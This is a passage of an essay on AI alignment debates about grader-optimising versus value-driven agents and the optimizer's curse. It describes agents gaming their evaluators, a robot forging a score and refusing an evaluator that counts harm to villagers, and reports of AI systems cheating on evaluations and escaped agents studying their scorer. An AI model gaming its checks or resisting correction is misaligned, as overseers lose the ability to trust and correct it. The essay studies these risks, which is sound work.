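Turner concedes that value-child can be fooled. He agrees with a commenter that value-child could read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, ask a friend to operate, and die. He adds that one of an agent's values can distort how it judges plans by another, as when an agent that wants luxury convinces itself that buying a golden laptop would help people by stimulating the economy. But Turner claims that value-child doesn't seek out such mistakes and will avoid the ones he foresees.

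### Why protecting the utility function isn't enough

The robot that judged futures by its present utility function had no reason to forge a delivery signal, and an agent can have the same reason not to tamper with the function itself. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function avoids harmful rewrites if it judges futures by its present function and foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour.

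Turner quotes Abram Demski's explanation of this idea and doesn't dispute it, but he says it doesn't resolve his example, because evaluation-child already judges futures this way. The child uses his present model of his mother, which he never alters, and that model rates the scribbles at 10 million. An agent that won't tamper with its evaluator can still look for plans that the evaluator overrates.

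The parable concerns the gap between the agent's utility and what its designers wanted. Evaluation-child makes no mistake by his own standards when he picks up the chalk, since he wants a high rating and gets one, though his mother is disappointed. When value-child dies in surgery, he has made a wrong prediction, which he would have avoided if he had known more. Better information helps value-child work hard, while evaluation-child uses it to find scribbles that get higher ratings.

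### Following an evaluator and aiming at its output

Byrnes thinks Turner's essays mix up two claims. The first is that an agent does what its evaluator favours. Byrnes considers this close to a tautology, at least for people, who do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent thinks about its evaluator's output and tries to make it high. This describes a hedonist, who plans how to feel good about his own thoughts, but not most people.

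Suppose the delivery robot, which scores the shortcut at 7.4, could arrange to receive a forged report saying that the bridge never fails. The shortcut would then score 8. A robot that aims at the score would arrange this, but one that aims at delivery would see no benefit, because it predicts that the report won't make the bridge any stronger. Both robots follow the rule "carry out the plan with the highest S(p)", but S(p) predicts a future score for the first robot and a delivery for the second.

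Turner replied that he had kept expecting to disagree but hadn't. He has no objection to evaluators inside an agent's mind. After an earlier conversation with Byrnes, he had added a note to his first essay limiting "grader optimisation" to cases where the actor mainly or only optimises the grader's output.

That definition makes the argument clearer, but the argument then covers fewer cases. If the timbers are rotten, both robots drive onto the bridge. The optimizer's curse also doesn't depend on motives. The planner in the door task did not have the goal of exploiting errors in its world model, yet more search led it to plans with lower predicted costs and worse results. Caring about results removes the incentive to look for the evaluator's errors, but a wide search will find some of them anyway.

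Turner's sketch of a value-driven agent raises this problem. The sketch is a short program, which he says leaves a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and asks a learned model for five possible changes. It adopts a change if the predicted result is better according to its diamond value, and repeats this until no suggested change is an improvement. This is hill climbing against an evaluator, the same kind of procedure that could keep raising the robot's speed until it tips over. Rohin Shah asked Turner what changes would turn the program into a grader-optimiser. The sketch is safer than a search over all plans only if the learned model seldom suggests plans that the evaluator overrates.

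### Planning may be too useful to give up

One commenter accepted that agents that use a utility function to choose plans could be dangerous, and asked what Turner wanted people to do. Planning works, so engineers may build it into AI systems on purpose, and systems may also learn to plan internally during training. The commenter knew of no safe substitute. The only approach he thought remotely close to working was to run much the same planning algorithm with a utility function that gives the system no incentive to disempower people. If he is right, researchers have to improve evaluators, and advice not to search for high-scoring plans doesn't help them.

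Wei Dai, another participant, argued that an AI that approximates the best of all possible plans will win a fair fight against one that limits its search.

Turner answered that he has nothing against planning, and that Wei Dai is wrong about which kind of agent would win the competition. An agent that considers every plan has to spend effort finding the most misleading plans possible, then more effort protecting its judgement from them. It would do better to ignore large parts of the space of plans. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that produce them. But he doesn't claim that this approach keeps the benefits of search without the risks, and he writes that value-child "will kill you" if someone gives him bad values.

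Turner is probably right that no successful agent will score all plans, because no agent could. But a careful agent could still lose to the rival in Wei Dai's argument, which only has to search more widely than the careful agent does. As we saw with best-of-n selection, moderate search can help a lot before further search starts to do harm. The careful agent therefore loses if it stops well before that point, unless its reckless rival goes far enough past it to lose instead.

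### Where good values come from

Shah gives the most detailed reply. He agrees that an agent motivated by evaluations has a reason to trick its evaluator, but he thinks the parable compares a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. He asks how the mother made value-child care about hard work. She might have ended up with "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

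The same could happen with diamonds. Suppose the trainers reward an AI for a plan that puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, because they think the diamonds are real. This strengthens the AI's desire for pictures. Or suppose they reward it for wanting to make pretty, transparent rocks, and years later it fills the universe with quartz. The AI doesn't fool itself in either case, but the designers still don't get their diamonds.

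Turner answers that values don't have to be exactly right. Someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds if they became extremely capable. He expects that an equally capable AI that cares about *evaluations* of diamonds would not. This is a fair reply to a demand for perfect values, but Shah didn't make that demand and was worried about an AI that values quartz instead of diamonds.

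Shah also thinks Turner underestimates what a grader could do. If the actor submits only a finished plan, such as "make this DNA sequence and release it in a pond", a grader can't tell what the sequence is for. A capable grader would see all the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. It would reject a plan to make the AI far more intelligent without also improving the grader. It could be wrong about some plans and still work, as long as the actor couldn't find and exploit its mistakes.

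Charles Foster defended Turner by comparing what designers have to get right for each kind of agent. For a grader-optimiser, they have to make the actor want high grades and also find a grader that the actor can't exploit. For a value-driven agent, they only have to make it want diamonds, because it then has its own reason to improve its judgement and guard against deception.

Shah replied that instilling good values and building a good grader are not separate problems. To instil the right values, trainers must judge an AI's plans accurately, because otherwise they will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values. Trainers who can do this already have a good grader. He called this argument very loose, and said it could fail if evaluation that is 80% of the way to a full solution is good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimiser needs more than 99%.

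Which of them is right may depend on whether the judge's errors have a pattern. If trainers judge 1,000 attempts and get 1% of them wrong at random, the AI receives 990 correct judgments and 10 wrong ones that have nothing in common, so it will probably learn the right thing. But suppose an actor searches 1,000 plans for the one that an equally accurate judge rates highest, and each plan has an independent 1% chance of an error large enough to rank it above every honest plan. The chance that the actor finds at least one such plan is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, so in this case a judge that is good enough for training is useless for choosing a plan.

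But if all ten errors involve pictures of diamonds, the AI learns a consistent lesson about pictures and may come to want them. Shah's argument is strong for errors of this kind. We should also expect people to make such errors, because they tend to be fooled by the same things each time.

By the end of a long exchange, Shah said he and Foster had basically converged. Foster still found direct values more promising, though not obviously so. Shah leaned towards graders for tasks where people don't yet know what they want. If nobody has decided between diamonds and sapphires, trainers can't instil the right preference, but a grader can give its highest grade to a plan that helps people decide.

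### An agent that distrusts its own evaluator

Turner expects value-driven agents to avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse by thinking about how they think. As Foster put it, an agent that scores every plan considers what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it *chose plans by method Y*. If it considered the method too, it would realise that scoring every plan would lead it to pick one it had overrated, and it would choose another method.

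Vivek Hebbar proposed a more exact version. In his model, the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that it can't compute, so it uses an evaluator that approximates that function. When the agent considers the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest", the evaluator can account for its own mistakes and the fact that a wide search would find them, so it gives the plan a low score. The agent will also replace its evaluator if it believes another is a better approximation.

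The earlier example with the uninspected bridges shows that this can work. One plan in 1,000 had a very unreliable score, and the robot made a worse choice after scoring 10,000 plans than after scoring 10. If it knows only how common the unreliable scores are, it can work out that it should stop after a few hundred plans, and its choice is then worth about 1.8 on average. That is far better than it would do by searching without limit, though not as good as it would do if it knew which scores to distrust.

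The robot still has to learn that one plan in 1,000 has an unreliable score. If it believes the figure is one in a million, it will think a search of 10,000 plans is safe. It also seems to have nothing except its evaluator to improve the evaluator with.

The agent can check its predictions against what happens. The robot expected to deliver the parcel, but it fell into the river, so the estimate was too high regardless of the evaluator's score. One commenter suggested modelling this with two evaluators, one for foresight and one for hindsight. For example, someone may expect to like coffee before tasting it, then find it disgusting.

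Mistaken values are harder to correct, because the agent also needs values to judge past results. The robot's utility function gives no weight to the villagers on the bridge, so when the robot reviews a fast delivery after each trip, it finds nothing wrong. If somebody offers it a new evaluator that counts harm to villagers, the robot turns it down, because by its present evaluator the change would lead to slower routes for no benefit.

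Hebbar's agent will accept only if it treats something outside its evaluator, such as the villagers' complaints, as evidence about the ideal function. As with Dewey's value learning, somebody has to supply the rule for what counts as evidence, and the agent can't check that rule against the ideal function.

The person whose question prompted Hebbar's proposal found it tempting but doubted that it described him. He didn't know his ideal utility function and had only learned of the concept from a blog, so he asked what he had been trying to approximate before then. He tries to improve his judgement by looking for patterns in his own and other people's mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas, studying philosophy, and talking to others. Turner also rejects the ideal function. He thinks people have only their various values, which guide their thoughts about how to think as well as everything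 else.

These methods don't require a perfect judge. A person can notice that two of his judgements conflict without knowing which is wrong, and people with different blind spots can correct each other. But the agent must not choose its new evaluator by a wide search, because the optimizer's curse applies to that choice too.

Wei Dai doubted that reflection is enough protection, because people already reflect and still join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Turner answered that in most such cases somebody else was shaping the ideas to win people over. Wei Dai replied that many of these beliefs came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner then raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but he didn't think this affected his original point. Wei Dai also suggested that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as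 much as that society does, and so run into as many bad ideas.

### Evidence from recent systems

Nobody in these exchanges denied that a wide search favours overrated plans, that value-child can make serious mistakes, or that an agent with the wrong values is dangerous. Turner and Shah both accept the use of graders in training. Their dispute is largely empirical. They disagree about whether agents trained with imperfect grades end up wanting the grades, the results, or something else, and about whether capable agents limit their own search when they should.

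Some recent behaviour resembles evaluation-child's, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks and the apparent interest of OpenAI's escaped agents in how their scorer worked. That interest is hard to explain unless the agents were in some sense pursuing the score. But an agent may also study a scorer because it has learned that this helps with many kinds of tasks, and we can't infer its final aim from one episode.

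The MONA experiments fit both Turner's and Shah's views in the dispute about training. Language models trained on flawed rewards learned multi-step tricks, but not when an action got no credit for later rewards. This fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on which habits it reinforces. It also fits Shah's view, since ordinary training turned errors in the evaluation into behaviour that nobody wanted.

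We can't yet answer this question by looking inside the agents. Nobody has found a score even in the small Sokoban network, let alone shown whether a more capable agent is aiming at one.

A better test would separate the motives by putting an agent in a situation unlike its training and making sure it understands two options, one that gets the result with a low score and one that gets a high score without the result. A grader-optimiser should choose the high score even if the method of getting it is new to the agent. An agent that cheats out of habit should choose the high score only if the method resembles one that earned rewards in training. Value-child should choose the result, and keep choosing it as he becomes more capable.
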